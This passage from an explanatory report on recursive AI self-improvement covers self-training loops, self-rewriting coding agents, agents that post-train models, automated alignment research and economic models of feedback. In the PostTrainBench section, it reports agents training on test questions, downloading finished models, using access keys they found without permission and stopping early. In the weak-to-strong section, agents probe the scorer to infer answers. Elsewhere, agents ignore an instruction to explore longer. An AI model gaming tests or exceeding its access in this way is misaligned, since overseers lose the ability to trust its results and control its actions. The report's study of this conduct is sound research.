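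The model's accuracy on the larger puzzles rose from about 10% to 20%, then stalled. A round with true answers raised it to 30%, even though those answers were only for small puzzles. Pass@32 hardly changed over three rounds, which fits Qi and colleagues' view that the loop mainly made existing solutions more reliable. Lucky guesses weaken this evidence, because a three-person puzzle has only eight possible answers and blind guessing would nearly always succeed within 32 attempts.

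The model also became better at judging answers. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones before training. After one round, it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong. This is recursive in a small way, since the training improved a skill that the next round uses. But the next two rounds added only 2.6 and 0.8 points, so the better judgement didn't accelerate the gains.

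The results again depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model hardly improved, but the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% when it could revise its answers after criticising them, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true answers. A larger model may therefore need much less outside help, at least on puzzles with clear rules. With more varied mathematics and science questions, the loop raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on 500 MATH problems by only 1.6 points.

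Training on majority-vote labels can also reinforce errors. If a model's most common answer is wrong, the vote labels it correct, and training makes it more common. Later votes will be more lopsided, so the model will also look more certain. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that loops like STaR often damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is especially harmful if the loop uses confidence to choose what to train on.

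An answer key doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On the common-sense test, which had five choices per question, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to find more right ones, they also got more bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. In arithmetic, the model's written steps gradually became nonsense, and the model stopped improving.

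Training repeatedly on unfiltered model output can cause model collapse, in which each generation inherits the previous one's errors and loses some of its variety. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that this kind of answer doesn't appear in them. The successor may then never produce it, and neither will any model trained on the successor's output. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from helping.

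Collapse can be avoided. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) describes several remedies from earlier studies, such as keeping the original human data in every round or adding fresh data. Loops like STaR also filter their data, and starting each round from the original model stops some errors from building up. Collapse is a greater risk for a developer who pretrains on large amounts of unchecked machine-written text than for one who fine-tunes on a few thousand checked solutions.

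### What gets a stalled loop moving again

When self-training stalls, the model usually needs information it can't supply itself. Correct answers are the most direct source. When GPT-J failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the right answer as a hint and trained it on the reasoning it then wrote, much as Shi and colleagues later did with chemistry questions. On the common-sense test, the hints raised the share of training questions with a usable solution from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. They hardly helped on GSM8K, because the model could rarely explain the answer even when given it.

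True answers may matter more at some stages of training than at others. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. It scored 53.3% with true answers in both stages, and the same when it used its own labels for the smaller puzzles and true answers for the larger ones. With its own labels in both stages, it scored 44.8%. A developer with few reliable answers might therefore do best to save them for problems the model can't yet judge.

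A strict outside check can help even if it never provides an answer. Sheen and Zhou show this for linear regression, the fitting of a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They start with a slightly wrong line and use it to generate new points, adding random noise to each. A verifier with access to the true line accepts only the points close to it. The accepted points therefore cluster around the true line, and fitting a new line to them reduces the original error.

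If the verifier's tolerance is small compared with the noise, repeating this process shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor per round. Halving the tolerance makes the original error's contribution to the squared error after one round about sixteen times smaller. If the tolerance is large, the verifier accepts nearly everything and the error persists. The noise is necessary because without it, every point the line generated would repeat the line's error. Too strict a check leaves few points to learn from. A language model is far more complicated than a line, but the result helps explain why loops need both varied attempts and an accurate verifier.

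Code tests and proof checkers can check far more attempts than people can. Zelikman and colleagues cite Polu and colleagues, who used expert iteration to train a model to write proofs in Lean. Lean gives feedback on whether a proof is valid, which the model may have been unable to determine itself. A failed test can also show where a program went wrong, which is more information than a pass or fail.

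Experiments extend the method to questions that no program can settle, such as whether a change to a training recipe helps, but they are slower and less reliable. If one idea in a hundred works and experiments wrongly confirm 5% of the bad ones, only about one apparent success in six is real. A model trained on all the apparent successes would mostly learn to propose ideas that look good by chance. Repeating the experiment on just those ideas would remove most of the false ones and require few additional experiments.

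New problems can help even when the verifier stays the same. After GPT-J had trained on adding numbers of up to five digits, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer numbers. The model quickly got better at the original sums, and it solved many with nine or ten digits, though its training had included none that long. A system like Absolute Zero generates new problems itself, but only ones its model can produce. A few problems from a field it rarely covers might help more than thousands of variations on its usual ones.

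### Whether a loop with outside help is still elicitation

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automatic process that builds on its own earlier results. The definition allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, as long as people don't have to label or correct the data while the process runs. Qi and colleagues study a stricter loop, in which a model receives only unlabelled problems. The broader definition is useful for asking how much human work a loop needs, but it doesn't show whether the model already had the resulting ability.

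AlphaZero shows that an ability gained by training on a model's own output need not have been latent in the model. AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned from the rules of the game and the results of its own play. The random network had no latent ability to beat the world champion at Go. The rules took very little space to write down, so a small amount of outside information, combined with a huge amount of computation, can produce a new ability.

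For language models, the most useful evidence is how likely success was before training. If the original model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a verifier that picks out the right answer provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. Most of what was needed to reach the answer came from the model, so it makes sense to call the result elicitation. If the original model succeeds once in a million attempts, a success provides about 20 bits but takes a million attempts on average. Each further bit doubles the number of attempts, so a pass-or-fail check quickly becomes impractical as correct answers become less likely.

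Training on easier problems first can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the model solves a simpler version of the problem once in a thousand attempts, and learning from that success raises its chance on the full problem from one in a million to one in a thousand. The two successes would take about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. A long series of such steps could take a model well beyond what it could originally do in practice, even though each step looked like elicitation.

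By this standard, the knights-and-knaves loop was mostly elicitation as long as the model supplied its own labels. The progress on long addition looks more like learning, since GPT-J got almost no sums right at first and was given the correct answers to thousands of them. The reinforcement learning on the robot-sorting puzzles, where Sun and colleagues rewarded partial success, is similar.

A loop that brings in outside information can therefore keep improving a model after its latent ability has run out, but the pace depends on how quickly useful checks and problems arrive. A proof checker can check a proof in seconds, whereas testing a new way to pretrain a model may take weeks and thousands of chips. AI systems that improved themselves this way would probably advance fastest at work that a computer can check quickly and with little compute, and more slowly at the parts of AI research that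 depend on large experiments.

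## AI systems that improve AI systems

In nearly all the training loops described so far, people wrote the code that ran each round and decided what the model should practise. AI agents can now do some of this work, but they do it better when the results can be scored quickly. With such scoring, agents have rewritten their own scaffolds, post-trained small models and found training methods that outperformed those designed by researchers. They have done much worse at deciding what is worth investigating.

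### Rewriting the scaffold

A scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit the scaffold it runs in. The Self-Taught Optimizer, an early system by Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Its score depends on how good the improved programs are. The program is then used to improve its own code, and a version with a higher score replaces it. The model's weights don't change.

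Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a similar loop for coding agents. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which has a command line and a file editor.
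2. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. A model reads the agent's test logs and suggests a new feature.
4. The agent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
5. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds of changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included finer editing tools and a routine that attempted a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt. Human engineers already used such methods, and the researchers had deliberately made the starting agent simple. The best agent on SWE-bench was about as good as the best human-built open-source agent, but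 not as good as the best closed ones.

The gains carried over to other models. The evolved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better in the original scaffold than the older Claude model that wrote the evolved scaffold, so the original scaffold seems to have hidden most of the newer model's advantage.

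Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the loop was recursive. In a comparison run, the original agent made every change, so later agents could get better at the test but did not help produce their successors. Scores in that run rose early and soon levelled off, while in the full system they kept rising, so some of the improvement apparently fed back into the ability to make improvements. The feedback was narrowly limited because people had fixed the model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents. One SWE-bench run also took about two weeks.

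*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by looking at whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Researchers haven't compared all the 2026 successors on equal terms, so it is unclear which is strongest. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor most directly relevant to recursion.

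The hyperagent design starts from the idea that programming is a special case, because getting better at it, unlike getting better at writing poetry, also makes an agent better at rewriting itself. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes changes in one program, and can rewrite both. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which was no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Their advantage appeared in other fields. At predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, their typical score rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original system stayed at 0. A version of the original that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, but the difference between that and the hyperagents' score could be due to chance.

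The researchers then took the change-making part from hyperagents that had worked on paper reviews and robot control, and used it to build agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the original change-making part typically made no progress, while the evolved one made large gains. The earlier runs had produced features that are useful in almost any field, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of scores. The ability to make improvements had itself improved, which is recursion in the strict sense. But the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain may come from fixing that. The experiments also don't show that improvement speeds up over time, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

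### Post-training another model

Agents can also change a model's weights. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they turn a base model into a useful one. Each agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one target test and ten hours on a single high-end chip, with no training data or starter code. It may search the web and use any training method, but it may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations.

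In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve one of Google's Gemma models at writing short Python programs. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in an initial check. The agent found a public set of programming examples, wrote a training script and added a filter to remove test problems. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and scored 28.7%. A final run with 30,000 examples scored 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees, plus the cost of the chip.

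The overall score is a weighted average, in which

weight of a test ∝ 1 / (score of official models − score of base models)

The official models are the ones the developers post-trained themselves. Their post-training raised scores by 27.5 points on the AIME mathematics contest and by 83.5 points on function calling, which means writing a correct request to a piece of software. A point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

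In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the official models scored 51.1%. Worked examples in the prompt, without any training, were enough to raise the base models to 18.1%, which is most of that gain. The agent's remaining lead came from function calling, where it scored 75.9% and worked examples scored 1.7%. On the other six tests taken together, the examples did about as well as the agent.

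Later agents did much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores from November for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 27.5% for the earlier GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Alibaba's official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79% of the gap. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, though that figure covers all four base models. The table shows the scores on each test:

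| | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Short programs | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate science questions | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 49.2 |

The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they trained a separate model for each test, whereas the official version is a single model that has to do everything. But developers typically use thousands of chip-hours for post-training, and the agents had only ten hours on one chip. That is far too little to teach a model school mathematics from nothing, so most of what the agents achieved must be elicitation. PostTrainBench is therefore fairly direct evidence that AI systems can bring out another model's latent capability by themselves, once someone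 has chosen the test.

Agents asked to improve a model sometimes break the rules. Rank and colleagues found agents training on test questions, downloading finished models, and using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. A model acting as judge checked for forbidden training data and substituted models, and gave offending runs the base model's score. Some agents also stopped early. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its ten hours were up.

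This work would become recursive only if a model's own post-training made it better at post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a step toward this by generating tasks on which agents can practice post-training. Training a model on agents' attempts at these tasks could put the skill into its weights, whereas most other methods put it into the scaffold.

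### Reaching a target that people set

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a training method for weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It is also an elicitation problem, because the aim is to bring out the strong model's existing abilities without giving it correct answers.

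Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to choose the better of two chat replies. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. One of their simpler methods compared each training example with others that the strong model represented similarly. If the weak teacher had given those examples the same label, the label was more likely to be right. The method used this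 and three other signs to pick the most trustworthy half of the examples, and training on that half recovered 75%.

The headline figure does not show what people contributed. They chose the problem, built the datasets, defined the score and gave each agent a different, vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. Agents that could plan their own work did better than those given a prescribed sequence of steps, because they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

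The 97% probably overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting the test. Some cheated by changing a single prediction and working out the correct answer from whether the score went up or down. On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both models. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

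Tests on new material gave mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, where it still recovered twice as much as the researchers' methods. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming results worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the one Wen and colleagues name had recovered 78% in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model. One failed trial of one method doesn't show how much of the agents' work would be useful at full scale.

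Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how slow the starting code is and does not mean that real training runs could be 52 times as fast. The results are still useful for comparing models because they all started from the same code.

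### Choosing what to investigate

Research also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and noticing when an approach has failed. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found in October that no publicly known system set its own research agenda or designed its successors.

Models show signs of progress on smaller decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well,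 the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

Agents have done worse at larger decisions, such as choosing what to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are weak judges of novelty, but human experts have run a stricter test.

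Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a good unpublished paper and had the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. They used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and additional money for chips.

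The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, which most of the project's collaborators had not expected. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days documenting a negative result. Both left more than half their credits unspent.

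The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, went similarly, except that this agent found better data and used up its credits in just over two days.

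Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Both rejections were clear enough that a little bias wouldn't have changed the outcome, but a stronger model might have. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and better models have come out since.

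The research group Epoch AI tested some of those newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six models real tasks from its own work and compared the results with its standard for employees. None met that standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's own index of model capabilities. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't build leading models, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI development.

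### How both sets of results can hold

The agents that beat Anthropic's researchers ran on Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.8, the model that failed the shadow evaluations. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the tasks.

An agent's success at research depends largely on how quickly it can find out that an idea is bad. Suppose that one idea in a hundred works. If a test takes two hours, an agent can run 400 tests in 800 hours and find about four good ideas, even if it chooses them at random. If a test takes a week, running continuously, the agent can finish only four in the same time, with about a 4% chance of finding a good idea. The slower the tests, the more the agent needs good judgement about which ideas to try. In the supervision experiment, training the student took less than two hours and a server returned a score. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could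 also run quick experiments, but they had no score to show whether the results answered the research question.

In both settings, agents left alone settled on a few ideas too early. Anthropic's researchers responded by giving each agent a different starting point, and the score then showed which directions were worth pursuing. The shadow evaluations had neither varied starting points nor such a score. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer, but the agents ignored the instruction.

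Attempts to improve a scaffold can go well or badly depending on the feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold with a fairly weak model, because it could run a programming test after every change. Kirgis and colleagues asked the much stronger Fable 5 to improve their research scaffold, but it had only the records of a few failed trial runs to work from. It read too much into single examples and made sweeping changes that didn't address the main problems.

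How far agents can take AI development therefore depends on how much of that work can be scored quickly and reliably. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. On that view, agents can already do much of what matters. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Elicitation is probably easy to score, since a developer can test a prompt, a scaffold or a small fine-tuning run within hours. A new idea for pretraining is much harder to score, because a result on a small model may not hold for a large one. The failed trial on Sonnet 4 illustrates this problem even for post-training.

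A model that could reliably judge research would change this, because developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected the bad papers, but there were no good papers, so it is unclear whether they can tell the difference. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

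## Whether the gains compound, in theory and in measured progress

Agents can already do some elicitation. For that to drive recursive self-improvement, each gain must also make further gains easier to find. Otherwise each gain uses up part of a limited supply, and progress slows as the supply shrinks.

### Using up a stock and renewing it

Suppose a trained model has 100 units of latent capability, and each round of elicitation brings out half of what is left. The rounds add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 100. If the model got better at elicitation and brought out 80% of the remainder each round, it would pass 99 units after three rounds instead of seven, but the limit would still be 100.

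Gains can continue only if something adds to the stock of latent capability. A better training algorithm can do this, because the next model will have abilities that the old weights lacked. New training signals, such as checked mathematics problems that AI writes itself, can also do it. But according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, getting models to learn efficiently from little data will probably take new ideas.

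Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, covers both situations with one ratio:

R = g / σ

Here g is the proportion by which a small step in capability raises the productivity of later research, and σ is the proportion by which the same step makes further progress harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

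When progress has a limit X, Burtsev makes research harder as capability x approaches it, with σ = 2 / (X − x). If X = 1 and g stays at 5, σ starts at 2 and R at 2.5, so improvements amplify. At x = 0.6, σ has risen to 5 and R has fallen to 1. Beyond that point, improvements continue but no longer amplify. A loop can therefore be truly recursive for a while and then slow down. Elicitation from fixed weights probably amplifies only briefly, while a new model design could raise the limit.

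### When progress speeds up by itself

Economists have a standard equation for research, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Then

improvement in A per year = A^(1 − b) × (research effort)^a

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and it's below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to A, the growth rate of A varies as

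A^a × A^(1 − b) / A = A^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if it is smaller. For a − b = 0.2, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

| a − b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
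| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the first case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. Some limit that the equation omits would stop this, but a small difference between a and b still matters a great deal.

The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio a / b, the return to research, is easier to measure because, when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1, the dividing line. But the estimates they list for algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole training process. With effort tripling each year, the ratio could be from 0.4 to 2.1.

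### How strong the loop is now

In practice research effort doesn't rise in step with A, because people still do much of the work and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three responses, each measured as a percentage change per 1% change in the input:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

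A self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips, requires a loop strength above 1. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each point makes research effort at least 15% more productive.

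They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so a loop strength of about 0.6 is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

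In a September 2026 guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar answer if the staff's fourfold figure is replaced with Redwood Research's more cautious one, a speed-up of about 1.6 times in engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. So the disagreement may be less about theory than about how much AI was helping.

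A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With a loop strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, the feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by

1 / (1 − loop strength)

as long as staff, chips and other inputs keep growing as before. Naam's estimate implies a pace 1.1 to 1.25 times what it would be without feedback, and a loop strength of 0.6 implies 2.5 times. If someone finds that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, the loop could therefore be only half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Burtsev makes a related point about fast progress in general. More staff or chips can speed up development without bringing it any closer to self-amplification, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

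Naam's main evidence is data from OpenAI on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The longest tasks they could do at an 80% success rate took a person about 15 minutes, and this hardly changed in the first seven months of 2026. On benchmarks, Naam would expect GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of research ability. It is weaker evidence about how much time the models save, since a model that needs one correction during a four-hour task can still save most of that time.

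*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, summarises another sceptical case, made by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This finding shows only that b is above zero. Progress can still speed up if AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models suddenly became good at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains that people had missed.

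Even if gains persist, they may produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 55. Even if the process needed no computation at all, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as elicitation and making models cheaper to run, and less with new architectures. Elicitation could therefore speed up before other parts of AI research but also run out of improvements sooner.

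### Experiments, chips and the length of a cycle

The largest dispute about the loop is whether extra thinking can replace extra computation. AI companies use most of their research computation for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed, unless they could get the same information from fewer or smaller experiments.

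The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments from how companies responded to changes in the prices of each, but their results were inconclusive. Randomly varying the labour and computation that research teams receive would test this directly, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest either running a cheaper version with AI labour or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

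The answer depends partly on whether experiments must grow along with the models. Training computation for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. A company whose chips grew at the average rate could run about a quarter fewer near-full-size experiments each year. If small experiments are informative enough, this hardly matters. But some new methods work much better in large models, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in a study of past algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

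capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training computation. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. In such a world, AI researchers could discover a large number of better algorithms and have to wait for new data centres before they could benefit.

More capable AI may also bring in the revenue to build those data centres. The additional chips help to train a better model, which brings in more revenue. This economic loop adds to the research loop, but building data centres takes much longer than editing code.

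Development time can limit the loop even when there are enough chips. In Burtsev's model, a gain speeds up research only after developers have built it into a successor. However much research takes place, a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per development cycle. With R = 1.5, a six-month cycle allows at most 2.25-fold growth in a year, while a one-month cycle allows about 130-fold. Developers can put better scaffolds and prompts into use within days, whereas a new base model takes most of a year, so feedback through elicitation can go through many more cycles before it reaches its limit.

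Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a loop strength of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's. The combined strength is 1.1, so the pair can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. Data from a single company can therefore understate the feedback in the industry.

### Anthropic's figures on code and productivity

Most of the public evidence on how much AI contributes to research comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as they had before AI wrote most of their code. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in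 May 2026, and notes that nobody has audited these figures.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the code figure still implies a large gain in productivity. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple version, code accounts for a third of the inputs to research, in the sense that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives twice the output. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality. If half of the new code were padding, the same formula would give 1.6 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

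Surveys give higher and less reliable numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt writes that the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview, taken literally, would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was low. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such effects badly. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

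### METR's study inside the company

METR later saw better data. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the newsletter thezvi, the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on the computation used for training and by agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

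METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. From all the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

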